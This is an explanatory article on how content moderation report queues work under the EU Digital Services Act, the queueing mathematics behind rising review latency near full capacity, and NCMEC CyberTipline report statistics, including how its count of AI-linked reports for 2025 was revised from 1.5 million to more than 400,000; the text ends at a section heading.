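# What moderation report queues show about human oversight when content generation becomes nearly free

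## How a report queue works and what its records measure

Content moderation means finding posts, images, files and accounts that break the law or an online service's own rules, and deciding what to do about them. Services find much of this material themselves, mostly with software. Other people report the rest. A user clicks a report button, a rights holder fills in a form, or a charity writes in about a hateful video. Each report joins a queue, and usually a person has to review it and decide. Generative AI has made both the material and the reports very cheap to produce, but each review still takes a person minutes and sometimes hours. These queues have been under heavy load for years, so their records are a practical place to study how well human review works when there is more to check than reviewers can handle.

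An *item* is one piece of content that may need a decision, such as a post, an image, a file or the output of an AI system. A *report* is a message in which a user, company or program states that an item may break a rule or law. Many services call a report a flag, and the term in EU law is notice. The *review queue* is the set of reported items waiting for a decision.

### One report, from click to appeal

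The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) specifies most of the steps between a report and its outcome, so an EU case is the easiest to follow. For example, a photographer might find her picture in a stranger's post on a large social network and report the post for copyright infringement.

*Fair Moderation Process*, by the legal scholar Husovec (2024), lists four things the form must let the photographer give: the exact location of the post, usually a web address; the reasons it is illegal; her name and contact details; and a statement that she makes the claim in good faith. For copyright, the reasons must cover who owns the picture and why no licence or legal exception allows the use. A report of child sexual abuse material needs far less explanation, and the sender may leave out their name. Once the photographer submits the form, Article 16 requires the service to confirm receipt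 "without undue delay" (Prighter's online copy of the Act, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

On many services, software handles the report first. It can merge the report with others about the same post, compare any picture in the post with a library of known material, or close the case with no person involved. Practice varies a good deal. For example, Automattic, which runs the blogging site Tumblr, reported that it used no automated means on these EU notices in the second half of 2025.

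The service then *triages* the reports, deciding which ones reviewers read first, later or never. The DSA sets part of this order by requiring services to prioritise notices from "trusted flaggers", a status that national regulators can grant to organisations with expertise and a record of accurate reporting. The photographer has no such status, so her report's place in the queue depends on the service's own ranking.

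Eventually a reviewer opens the report, looks at the post, reads the reporter's explanation and decides whether to leave the post up, remove it, reduce its visibility or perhaps suspend the account. If a notice would let a diligent host recognise that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the host is treated as knowing about it and can lose its protection from liability if it does nothing.

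The service tells the photographer what it decided. If it takes the post down, it sends the poster a "statement of reasons", which must cite the law or contract term behind the decision, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Either of them then has at least six months to complain. If the poster did buy a licence and attaches it to his complaint, the service must review its decision in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", as quoted by Prighter. After that, he can take the dispute to an independent settlement body.

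Appeals also create a large amount of work. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions inside the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People mostly appeal the decisions they think they can win, so neither percentage measures the share of all decisions that are wrong.

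### Volume, latency and error

Three measurements describe the condition of a queue. *Report volume* is the number of reports that arrive in a given period. *Latency* is the time from a report's arrival to the decision on it. The *error rate* is the share of decisions that are wrong, and expressing it properly takes several numbers.

Volume means little without the number of people available. Take ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on decisions, or 3,600 minutes between them. If a careful decision takes three minutes, their *review capacity* is 1,200 items a day. With 1,000 reports arriving daily, *utilisation*, the work arriving divided by review capacity, is 0.83. Now let each decision take four minutes instead of three, with the same staff and the same 1,000 reports. Capacity drops to 900, utilisation rises to 1.11, and the *backlog*, the reports that have arrived and have no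 decision yet, grows by 100 a day for as long as nothing changes. (Waits lengthen sharply even before utilisation reaches 1.)

If a service has 10,000 posts and 100 of them break a rule, the *prevalence* of violations, meaning their share of all items, is 1%. Suppose a moderation program removes 80 posts, and 60 of them broke a rule. The other 20 are *false positives*, items acted on though they broke no rule. The 40 violations it missed are *false negatives*. *Precision* is the share of items marked as violations that really are violations, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of all violations that the program caught, here 60 out of 100, or 60%.

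Accuracy, the share of all 10,000 judgements that were correct, is 99.4% in this example, but a program that never removed anything would score 99%. Facebook similarly reported an accuracy of 1.00 but a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025, according to figures collected in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

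Recall is also the hardest of these numbers to measure. To count the 40 missed posts, someone must look at posts that nobody reported, and on a large service, *coverage*, the share of items that a person examines, is small. The usual remedy is a *random audit*, in which reviewers carefully examine a random sample of items to estimate the overall error rate. A separate quantity, the *valid share*, is the share of reports that turn out to be right. It measures the accuracy of the people who send reports, so it can be very low even when a queue's reviewers are excellent.

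### Who reports and who reviews

On the big social networks, paid staff review users' reports, and many of them work for outside contractors. The company can hire more reviewers if it chooses to spend the money, but it has less freedom to turn reports away. An *intake limit* is any rule that restricts how much may enter the queue, whether by cap, price, delay or identity check. Husovec reads the DSA as forbidding services to cap notices per account or internet address just to hold down their workload, though they can still act against people who abuse the system.

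Elsewhere the reviewers are volunteers. On AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about the past, they remove jokes, bare links, falsehoods and any answer that is not thorough. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), a researcher and one of the forum's moderators, describes a team short of time and support. The team has no employer who can add shifts. Volunteer teams also seldom publish counts or waiting times, so the evidence about them is mostly testimony like hers.

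A national clearinghouse receives its reports from companies. The main example is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the centre once they know of it. The centre's analysts work out which police force should handle each case and pass it on. A missed report can leave a child in danger, so the trade-off between speed and thoroughness has much more serious consequences than it does for a disputed photograph.

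Software maintainers, often a handful of volunteers, receive reports from outside researchers who believe they have found a security flaw in a program. The maintainers must understand the claim, try to reproduce the fault and judge whether an attacker could use it, which can take hours for one report. A groundless report may look convincing until someone has done most of this checking, so it can be harder to dismiss than a groundless moderation flag, which a moderator can often reject at a glance.

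### What "nearly free" changes

Text has been easy to distribute for decades, and generative AI has now reduced the effort of producing a plausible item relative to the effort of judging it. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Narayanan lists fifty kinds of submission where the sender's effort has fallen close to zero, including takedown notices, code contributions to open-source projects and fake tips to whistleblower lines. In one of his examples, the time needed to draft a sales email at a Californian security firm fell from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

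If a recipient needs two minutes to read such an email and decide what to do with it, one reader could keep up with seven writers at the old speed, with time to spare. At the new speed, a single writer keeps nearly three readers busy. The example comes from a trade magazine and concerns one firm, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact ratio. When a program sends the messages unattended, the writer spends almost no time on them.

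The effort put into a message also used to be evidence about its sender. Narayanan summarises a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. Applicants who used AI got more callbacks, but the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 51%, and employers turned to other signals such as work history. Hiring differs from moderation, but a reviewer who once took a careful, specific message as a sign of a serious sender has the same problem as those employers.

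Nearly free content generation can add to reviewers' workload in three ways. It can increase the number of items, which produces more violations to report even if the share of items that break the rules stays the same. It can increase the number of reports per item, once programs write reports too. And it can increase the time needed to judge each report. Gilbert gives an example of the third effect. Her team used to assess whether an answer showed expertise, and now it must also assess whether a human wrote it. They sometimes get this wrong and ban real people, who may then appeal. The three effects multiply, so if the number of items, the reports per item and the minutes per report each rise by a quarter, the workload almost doubles.

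### The European templates

Most of the comparable data on large commercial queues comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Since February 2024 the Act has required online services, other than small ones, to publish transparency reports on their moderation, but companies initially chose their own formats and categories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* replaced these with common templates, which companies had to use for data from 1 July 2025 onward. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report twice a year and other covered services report once a year, all within two months of the end of the reporting period.

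| Table in the template | What companies enter | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notices (Article 15(1)(b)) | Notices received, items named in them, actions taken, median hours to action; trusted flaggers separately | Volume, latency, a rough valid share |
| Own-initiative measures (Article 15(1)(c)) | Restrictions that no notice or official order prompted, and how many followed purely automated detection | Work that bypasses the report queue |
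| Complaints, disputes and suspensions (Articles 15(1)(d) and 24(1)) | Appeals, outcomes and median hours; outside disputes; suspensions for clearly unfounded notices | Contested errors, abuse of reporting |
| Automated means (Articles 15(1)(e) and 42(2)(c)) | Measures and notices that machines alone handled; accuracy, precision and recall | Machine share, machine error |
| Staff (Article 42(2)(a) and (b)) | In-house and contracted moderators in full-time equivalents, and by language; largest platforms only | Part of review capacity |

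In these tables, two notices about the same video count as two, and one notice that names ten posts counts as one notice and ten items. The median time runs from receipt of a notice to the action on it, and companies may leave out every case in which they decided not to act. A service could therefore take a day over the notices it upholds and a month over those it rejects, and publish a median of 24 hours. The median also excludes notices still in the backlog when the reporting period ends.

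The notices table covers only claims that something is illegal. A user's report that a post breaks the service's own rules is not a notice under Article 16, yet the European Commission found that such rules were the basis for 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. The templates also have no column for the size of the backlog or the minutes a decision takes, so utilisation cannot be calculated from them alone. Companies must report accuracy figures for their automated systems, but figures for human reviewers are optional. In a separate free-text form, services must give some measure of users' exposure to violating content and, where applicable, the average number of views before they act.

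Alongside the half-yearly totals, the Commission runs a public database of individual statements of reasons. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) points out that the database's categories now match those of the templates, so the two can be compared at scale. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for eight social media platforms and found large mismatches. Snapchat's transparency report listed 2,961 actions that followed ordinary notices, while the database listed about 1.76 million. X reported 388,095 such actions but had none in the database under that heading. These mismatches alone don't show which figure is more accurate, since they may come from different counting methods as easily as from mistakes. Companies may also correct their published reports. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026)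 replaced the first version after about a month.

The first transparency reports in a common format covered July to December 2025 and came out in February 2026. There is now a second round, and the European Commission's index lists August 2026 editions for most of the largest platforms, including YouTube, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X. For Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, it links only to the companies' own archives. Two half-years can be compared, but they are too few to show much of a trend. The third round is due by the end of February 2027, along with the first full-year figures from smaller services.

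## Why waiting times rise suddenly near full capacity

A review team that handles reports within minutes at 80% of capacity can take an hour at 99%, even with the same staff working at the same speed. The explanation requires only school algebra.

### Arrivals, capacity and Little's law

Let *A* be the number of reports that arrive per hour, *m* the minutes a reviewer needs for one item, and *n* the number of reviewers at work. In this notation, review capacity *C* (in items per hour) and utilisation *u* are:

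*C* = 60*n* / *m*

*u* = *A* / *C*

Ten reviewers who need five minutes per item can each decide 12 items an hour, or 120 together. If 108 items arrive each hour, utilisation is 0.9.

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the backlog to latency. If *B* is the average backlog and *W* the average latency in hours, then:

*B* = *A* × *W*

If 108 reports arrive each hour and each spends an average of five minutes (a twelfth of an hour) in the system, the average backlog is nine. The law holds regardless of how irregularly reports arrive or what order reviewers read them in, as long as the backlog doesn't keep growing. It can also be used to calculate average latency from the backlog. A service that receives 1,000 reports a day and has an average of 3,000 undecided has an average latency of three days, even if the median it publishes is different.

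A backlog grows by exactly the number of arrivals minus the number of departures, so its growth is also informative, even without staffing data. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, had about 300 open pull requests (proposed code changes) in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Roughly 200 more had arrived than the maintainers had closed. Over the same period, the monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled.

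### Ten reviewers as one server

The simplest model treats the ten reviewers as one very fast server that decides 120 items an hour. Suppose that reports arrive at random moments and that review times vary randomly around their average. A new report then finds, on average, the usual backlog *B* ahead of it. The server needs 1/*C* hours for each of those reports and another 1/*C* for the new one, so *W* = (*B* + 1) / *C*. Replacing *B* with *A* × *W*, from Little's law, and rearranging gives:

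*W* = 1 / (*C* − *A*)

Latency depends on the spare capacity, *C* − *A*, and the spare capacity shrinks towards zero as arrivals approach 120.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average latency | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 96 | 80% | 2.5 minutes | 4 |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes | 19 |
| 119 | 99.2% | 1 hour | 119 |
| 132 | 110% | no stable average | grows by 12 an hour |

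Raising arrivals from 60 to 96 an hour adds a minute and a half to the wait, while the much smaller increase from 108 to 119 adds 55 minutes.

Reports can queue even when a team can handle more than it receives, because they arrive at random and take different amounts of time to review. If they came at even intervals and each took the same time, nobody would wait. Instead, reviewers sometimes have nothing to do and at other times face several reports at once, and they can't save idle minutes for later. A team with room for 12 extra items an hour soon clears the backlog from a busy spell, but a team with room for only one takes far longer, and the next busy spell often begins before it has finished.

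At 132 arrivals an hour, the backlog keeps growing. After a week of round-the-clock work it reaches about 2,000 items, and a new report handled in order of arrival will wait almost 17 hours. An eleventh reviewer raises capacity to 132, which leaves no spare capacity to reduce the backlog. A twelfth raises it to 144, but with 12 spare decisions an hour, the team needs another full week to clear the first week's backlog.

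The pooled server distorts the review time, because it finishes each item in 30 seconds while a real reviewer takes five minutes. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents that refer some decisions to human operators, uses the standard formula for separate operators, in which the average wait before review is *P* / (*C* − *A*) and *P* is the probability that a new item finds everyone busy. For ten reviewers and 108 arrivals an hour, *P* is about 0.67, which gives a wait of 3.3 minutes and a total of 8.3 minutes including the review. At 119 arrivals, the total is about 63 minutes. The pooled model is therefore noticeably off when the team has spare capacity, but it becomes nearly accurate as the team approaches its limit.

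*SARC* also compares the wait with how long an action stays reversible. If an AI agent's payment becomes final after 30 minutes, a human check that takes an hour on average will usually come too late, even though utilisation is below 1 and the queue is stable.

### Bursts, slow cases and reports that drop out

The formula assumes that the average arrival rate stays constant and that one arrival doesn't make another more likely. Real reports often come in clusters, after a news event or a coordinated campaign. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people checking AI output, give the usual correction, known as Kingman's approximation:

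average wait before review ≈ *u* / (1 − *u*) × (*v*ₐ + *v*ₛ) / 2 × average time per item

Here *v*ₐ measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and *v*ₛ how irregular the review times are. Each is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and each equals 1 in the simple model. With 108 arrivals an hour, the pooled server's wait before review is 4.5 minutes. If clustering raises *v*ₐ to 5, the wait triples to 13.5 minutes. With 119 arrivals an hour, the same clustering raises the wait from just under an hour to about three hours. The queue still becomes unstable at a utilisation of 1, but bursts make waits much longer as utilisation approaches that point.

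Suppose a team can decide 120 reports an hour and 600 extra reports arrive at once. If 60 reports normally arrive each hour, the team has 60 spare decisions an hour and clears the extra reports in ten hours. If 108 normally arrive, it has only 12 spare decisions an hour and needs 50 hours. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), which models a moderation queue, treats arrivals as stable because decisions take minutes or hours while the historical data cover months or years. It acknowledges that a coordinated flood of toxic content could overwhelm such a system.

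Uneven review times also lengthen waits. In one illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, a manual task takes an hour on average, with little variation. An AI-assisted task averages 51 minutes. Most need only a half-hour check, but about one in seven contains an error that the check misses and that later takes a long time to repair. When tasks arrive at half the rate the manual process can handle, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual queue and 42 for the assisted one. Assistance shortens the wait only above about 76% of manual capacity, where the time saved outweighs the effect of the uneven task times. They chose these numbers to show the mechanism, and nobody has measured them in a moderation team.

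Repairs and appeals also count as arrivals. If one decision in ten comes back for another review, 108 new reports an hour become 108 / 0.9 = 120 reviews an hour. A team that can handle 120 an hour then has no spare capacity, although counting only new reports would suggest that a tenth was free. Reviewers can shorten the queue by spending less time on each item, and in the same model they rationally leave more low-risk items unchecked as congestion grows. But if hurried decisions lead to more appeals, reviewers spend some of the saved time handling them.

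The simple model also assumes that every report waits until someone decides it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Two of its four authors work at Meta, and it describes content moderation as an overloaded system, in which arrivals exceed review capacity. In its model, an item can leave the queue unreviewed and cause no further harm, for example when people stop viewing a post.

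If 132 reports again arrive each hour, reviewers can handle 120, and each waiting report has a 5% chance per hour of dropping out, the backlog grows only until 5% of it equals the excess of 12, which happens at 240 reports. By Little's law, the average time in the queue is then about 1.8 hours, but one report in eleven never gets a decision. A stable queue is therefore weak evidence that a service has enough reviewers, unless the service also publishes how many reports lapse. Reviewing items in a better order cannot remove the shortage either. Gocmen and colleagues show that when arrivals exceed capacity, the harm done while items wait is at least proportional to the gap between the two, whichever items reviewers pick first.

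### Facebook's queue simulator

A company with thousands of reviewers and many queues needs more than a formula for one pooled team. *QUEST*, by Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), describes a simulator that Facebook built to model such a system. They explained that the textbook results didn't fit because arrival and review rates changed over time, capacity didn't match arrivals, and the harm from a delay depended on how many people would view a post, which nobody knows when the post enters the queue.

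The simulator's main parts are jobs, queues and reviewers. A *job* is one review task attached to one piece of content. User reports and automated flags both create jobs, and a report about a whole page can turn into separate jobs for its posts. Two users who report the same post at different times can create two jobs. A *queue* holds jobs of a similar kind, such as suspected hate speech from one region. A *reviewer* takes jobs only from queues that match their skills, such as the languages they read. They can call an item harmless, act on it or pass it to someone else.

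QUEST replays historical jobs using the time each one took and the times reviewers logged in and out. Whenever a reviewer becomes free, the program assigns them the highest-priority job they can do. Jobs can also move between queues, or pause and reopen later, as with a video that needs repeated checks. Analysts might then add jobs to imitate an election, or remove reviewers with a particular skill, and see how backlog and latency change. Live experiments were a poor substitute because hiring and retraining are hard to reverse, and because reviewers serve several queues, so a trial in one disturbs the others. Facebook also used the simulator to compare priority rules and to decide how much automatically flagged content people should double-check.

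One example shows the same steep rise as the table above. Managers consider moving a queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to a team in Texas. The Texas team has 1,660 reviewer hours available and 1,601 hours of work, a utilisation of 96.4%. The move would add 52 hours of work and bring utilisation to 99.6%. In the simulation, this 3% increase in work makes average latency seven times as long, raising it from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about three minutes to more than 22).

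Spare capacity falls from 59 hours to 7, so the simple formula, 1 / (*C* − *A*), predicts that latency will rise by a factor of 8.4. In the simulation it rises by a factor of 7.1, though the close match may be partly luck. Makhijani and colleagues warn that their plots use simulated data with disguised values to protect company information, so the example is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for any particular waiting time at Facebook.

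The paper also shows how easily a manager can misjudge utilisation. Reviewers' productive hours often fall short of their working hours, and Facebook estimated the difference from signs such as an idle mouse and keyboard. In the ten-person team, six unproductive minutes per reviewer in every hour would cut capacity from 120 to 108 reports an hour and raise utilisation from 90% to 100%. Utilisation can also differ by language. Suppose nine of the ten reviewers read only English and one reads only Polish, and 95 English and 13 Polish reports arrive each hour. The team as a whole is at 90%, but the Polish queue grows by one report every hour.

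### When load compounds and capacity does not

All these calculations hold average arrivals steady. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considers what happens over several years if the work grows by a percentage each year while the institution adds reviewers at a constant pace.

Measure the load in reviewer minutes, *A* × *m*. If arrivals grow by 18% a year and minutes per item by 10%, the load grows by about 30%, since 1.18 × 1.10 ≈ 1.30. Call this compound growth rate *g*. Capacity, also in reviewer minutes, grows each year by a fixed fraction *r* of its starting level, as it would if an office hired the same number of people every year. If utilisation starts at *u*₀, below 1, then after *t* years it is:

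*u*(*t*) = *u*₀ (1 + *g*)ᵗ / (1 + *rt*)

The load overtakes capacity when this reaches 1. Taking logarithms gives the crossing time *t*\*:

*t*\* = [ln(1/*u*₀) + ln(1 + *rt*\*)] / ln(1 + *g*)

Because *t*\* appears on both sides of the equation, one has to find it by trial or with a computer, unless capacity is constant, in which case *r* is zero and the second term disappears. With constant capacity, an office that starts at 50% utilisation and whose load grows 30% a year reaches full capacity after 2.6 years. If it adds a fifth of its original staff every year, it reaches full capacity after about 5.5 years.

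Utilisation always crosses 1 eventually, and only once. Its logarithm is *t* ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1/*u*₀) − ln(1 + *rt*), which starts below zero because *u*₀ is less than 1. The first term grows in proportion to time and the last only logarithmically, so the total eventually becomes positive. It crosses zero only once because its second derivative, *r*² / (1 + *rt*)², is never negative, and a curve that starts below zero and never bends downward can't cross zero twice.

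In this formula, a one-off increase in staff appears only inside a logarithm. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays full capacity by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Doubling again adds another 2.6 years but requires twice as many new reviewers. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years. The ten reviewers at 90% utilisation would reach full capacity in about five months, and adding ten more would delay that until about three years from now.

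Slower growth has a larger effect. Cutting growth from 30% to 15% multiplies the remaining time by 1.9, and stopping it prevents the crossing. Naito uses this contrast to argue for capping the work that enters review.

The crossing date also overestimates how long the queue will work well. For the pooled team, with 60 arrivals an hour growing at 30% a year, average latency starts at one minute and takes about two years and three months to reach five minutes. It reaches an hour about four months later, and overload follows within two weeks. Real waits would lag a little behind these averages, because a queue takes longer to settle as it nears capacity. Still, a manager who watched only latency would see little sign of trouble for more than two years, then have a few months to recruit and train people.

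### How far the argument holds

The mathematics is sound, and Naito calls it elementary, but that doesn't show that it describes any real institution. He calls the underlying constraint "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity", and he collected no data of his own. In a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed values, hiring and training alone failed in year five in the median case. That result depends on the ranges he chose, including 10% to 40% annual growth in minutes per item, for which he says there is no direct evidence.

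Growth may also stop compounding. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%. He points out that these are one-time increases. Once most authors have adopted the tools, this source of growth runs out, so a team needs only one round of hiring to handle it. If arrivals at the ten-person team rose by half to 162 an hour and stayed there, 14 reviewers could keep up indefinitely, or 15 with a shorter wait. Unattended programs that file reports are a harder case, because the number of human users doesn't limit them.

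Capacity can grow faster than linearly. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about double the previous year's number. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. Papers per committee member therefore fell by about a third in peer review, one of the fields to which Naito applies his argument. A conference has an unusual advantage because its authors, 75,000 in this case, are also potential reviewers, while a patent office can't recruit its applicants in the same way. One year's headcount also doesn't show much about how carefully the new members read, and Verma notes that much reviewing falls to unpaid and already overburdened early-career researchers.

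The most important doubt about Naito's analysis is whether AI will keep increasing capacity. He argues that AI assistance gives only a bounded, one-time gain because an accountable person must still verify what the machine has checked. But if the tools keep improving, capacity may compound too. His formula covers this case. If capacity grows at a compound rate *h*, the load overtakes it only if *g* is greater than *h*, after ln(1/*u*₀) / [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)] years. The theory doesn't predict which rate will be higher. An office that starts at 50% utilisation, with load growing by 30% a year, reaches full capacity after 8.7 years if capacity grows by 20% a year, and never does if capacity also grows by 30%.

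Bartolucci and Vivo show that an assistive tool, however fast, relieves an overloaded team only if checking its work and repairing the errors that slip through take less human time on average than a fully manual decision. The overloaded team described earlier receives 132 items an hour at five minutes each, which makes 660 minutes of work for 600 minutes of attention. If assisted items need four human minutes each in total, the team must use the tool for more than 45% of all items before the backlog stops growing. If they need more than about four and a half minutes, the team stays overloaded even when it uses the tool for everything.

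If arrivals grow 30% a year and staffing stays the same, human time per item has to fall by about 23% every year to offset the growth. A five-minute decision would have to take 81 seconds after five years and 22 seconds after ten. Twenty-two seconds is hardly enough to read a copyright complaint about a disputed licence, so by then a machine would in effect be making the decision.

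## What has happened to report volumes

The load in the last section's examples grew by a fixed percentage every year, but few services publish enough data to test that assumption. One of the longest public records comes from the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, according to NCMEC (2025), and 21.3 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The number of reports that mentioned generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and an initially reported 1.5 million in 2025, which NCMEC has since revised to "more than 400,000".

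### How 1.5 million AI-linked reports became 400,000

NCMEC's reporting form has a "Generative AI" box, which its technical instructions reserve for files the company believes are AI-made. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies use the box much more loosely. Some tick it when a user prompts an AI tool for abuse images or uploads a known image to one. Others tick it when they find a known image in data they are about to train a model on. Unless the company adds an explanation, a newly generated image and a twenty-year-old photograph can look the same in the statistics.

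Amazon's reports came from scanning data before using it to train its models. The company compared billions of images, videos and other items from the public web with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It set a loose threshold for a match so that it would miss very little. The resulting reports did not include the file, its hash, or any information about a suspect or location. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, calculates that Amazon AI Services' reports rose from 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025.

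In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported 485,000 AI-linked reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Other news outlets and the press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made material.

Most of them didn't concern abuse material either. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that human reviewers had gone through all 1,098,047 reports from 2025 and confirmed 4,376, or 0.4%. The company withdrew the rest as false positives. Amazon Photos, where people verify each match, reported 21,437 images in the same year, according to Amazon's transparency report, which is about five times as much confirmed material as the million unchecked reports contained.

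NCMEC revised its public figures sometime between May and August 2026. The first column below comes from the May version of its page *Generative AI (GAI)*, and the second from the August version.

| AI-linked reports for 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, no actionable information | 1.1 million | not listed |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
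| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| Use of AI unclear | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Published total | 1.5 million | more than 400,000 |

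The page gives no reason for the change, but Amazon's withdrawal explains nearly all of it, since 1.5 million minus 1.1 million leaves 400,000. The unclear group also grew by about 67,000, and without that growth the remaining categories would add up to only about 330,000. NCMEC may have reclassified some reports or received more information about them, as it often does after publishing a figure.

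About half of the 400,000 reports contain too little information to show how AI was involved. The three categories for users who made, held or altered material add up to 182,000, which is the safest number to quote for AI-related offending in the 2025 reports.

The growth rate also needs correcting. A rise from 67,000 to 400,000 is sixfold, but Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those had the AI box ticked, reports from other companies and the public rose elevenfold, from about 36,000. Their reports also kept increasing during 2025. Removing Amazon from the newspaper's half-year figure of 485,000 leaves 105,000 reports for January to June, which implies roughly 300,000 for July to December. These are rough estimates, because NCMEC's own mid-year count, quoted in HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*, was 440,419.

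### Counting AI-made files instead of reports

Since October 2023 the form has also let companies mark individual files as AI-generated. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000 in the reports they received. Companies therefore did not mark at least nine in ten of the AI-made files they sent. The file tags greatly undercount AI-made files, even though the box on the form greatly overcounted AI-related reports.

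Even if all 158,000 AI-made files had arrived in 2025, they would make up less than 0.3% of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies sent that year. The true share is probably higher, because staff can only count the files they examine and recognise as synthetic, and recognition gets harder as image generators improve.

AI-made files may take up a larger share of the human work than of the files. NCMEC's software recognises images that analysts have already labelled, but a newly generated image usually has no match, so a person has to look at it. Analysts labelled 14.6 million files in 2025. If all 158,000 AI-made files arrived that year, as assumed above, they would be about 1% of the labelling work.

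The number of confirmed AI-generated abuse images is rising. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the previous year's monthly rate. These figures count actual images, while the AI-linked report counts depend on ticked boxes, so they are better evidence of real growth, although a hotline can also find more images by searching harder.

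### What the 21.3 million reports contain

Companies sent 21.2 million of the 2025 reports, and members of the public sent the other 170,193, or 0.8%. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but only about 300 reported anything that year, and eight of them sent 81% of the total. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) attributes nearly 11 million reports to Meta and more than 3.6 million to TikTok. With so few large senders, one engineering decision at one company can noticeably change the national total.

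Much of the material is duplicated. By NCMEC's count, 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted were unique. A file counted as unique can still be old. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over the past 20 years. Duplicates increase the count more than they increase analysts' work because software can match most of them to an existing label, although each report may still identify a different suspect.

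NCMEC escalated just over 53,000 reports, about one in 400, to the police as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The staff and software that find those cases also have to search the rest, so a large volume of poor reports can delay the urgent ones even if no poor report leads to an investigation.

More than 10% of company reports had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. Amazon's 1.1 million reports account for about half of these, and withdrawing the false positives should sharply reduce the proportion. Other companies had the same problem on a smaller scale. At Grindr, a dating app, the share of reports with any location information fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025.

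Even with a location, a report can be of little use. According to the Senate committee's summary, which draws on a letter from NCMEC, TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation. Where police gave feedback on Snapchat's reports, they judged over 80% unusable. Investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open a case, according to The Washington Times (2026). Police probably don't give feedback on randomly selected reports, so these percentages may not hold for all of a company's submissions.

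NCMEC sorts reports into *referrals*, which usually contain user details, imagery and a possible location, and *informational* reports, which lack the necessary detail or concern viral images that many people have already reported. For 2025 it lists 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to 23.3 million, two million more than the total.

Some reports are probably counted more than once. In its notes on differences between its published datasets, NCMEC explains that when a report may be relevant to several jurisdictions, it counts towards the total of each one. If a man in Brazil sends an abuse image to someone in Portugal, the CyberTipline receives one report but may list it under both countries. If about one in eleven reports were counted in exactly two places, that would be enough to produce the gap. NCMEC doesn't apply this explanation to the 2025 totals,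 but the numbers are consistent with it. If it is right, dividing 4.5 million by 21.3 million would not give the correct share of informational reports.

### Why the total fell and then levelled off

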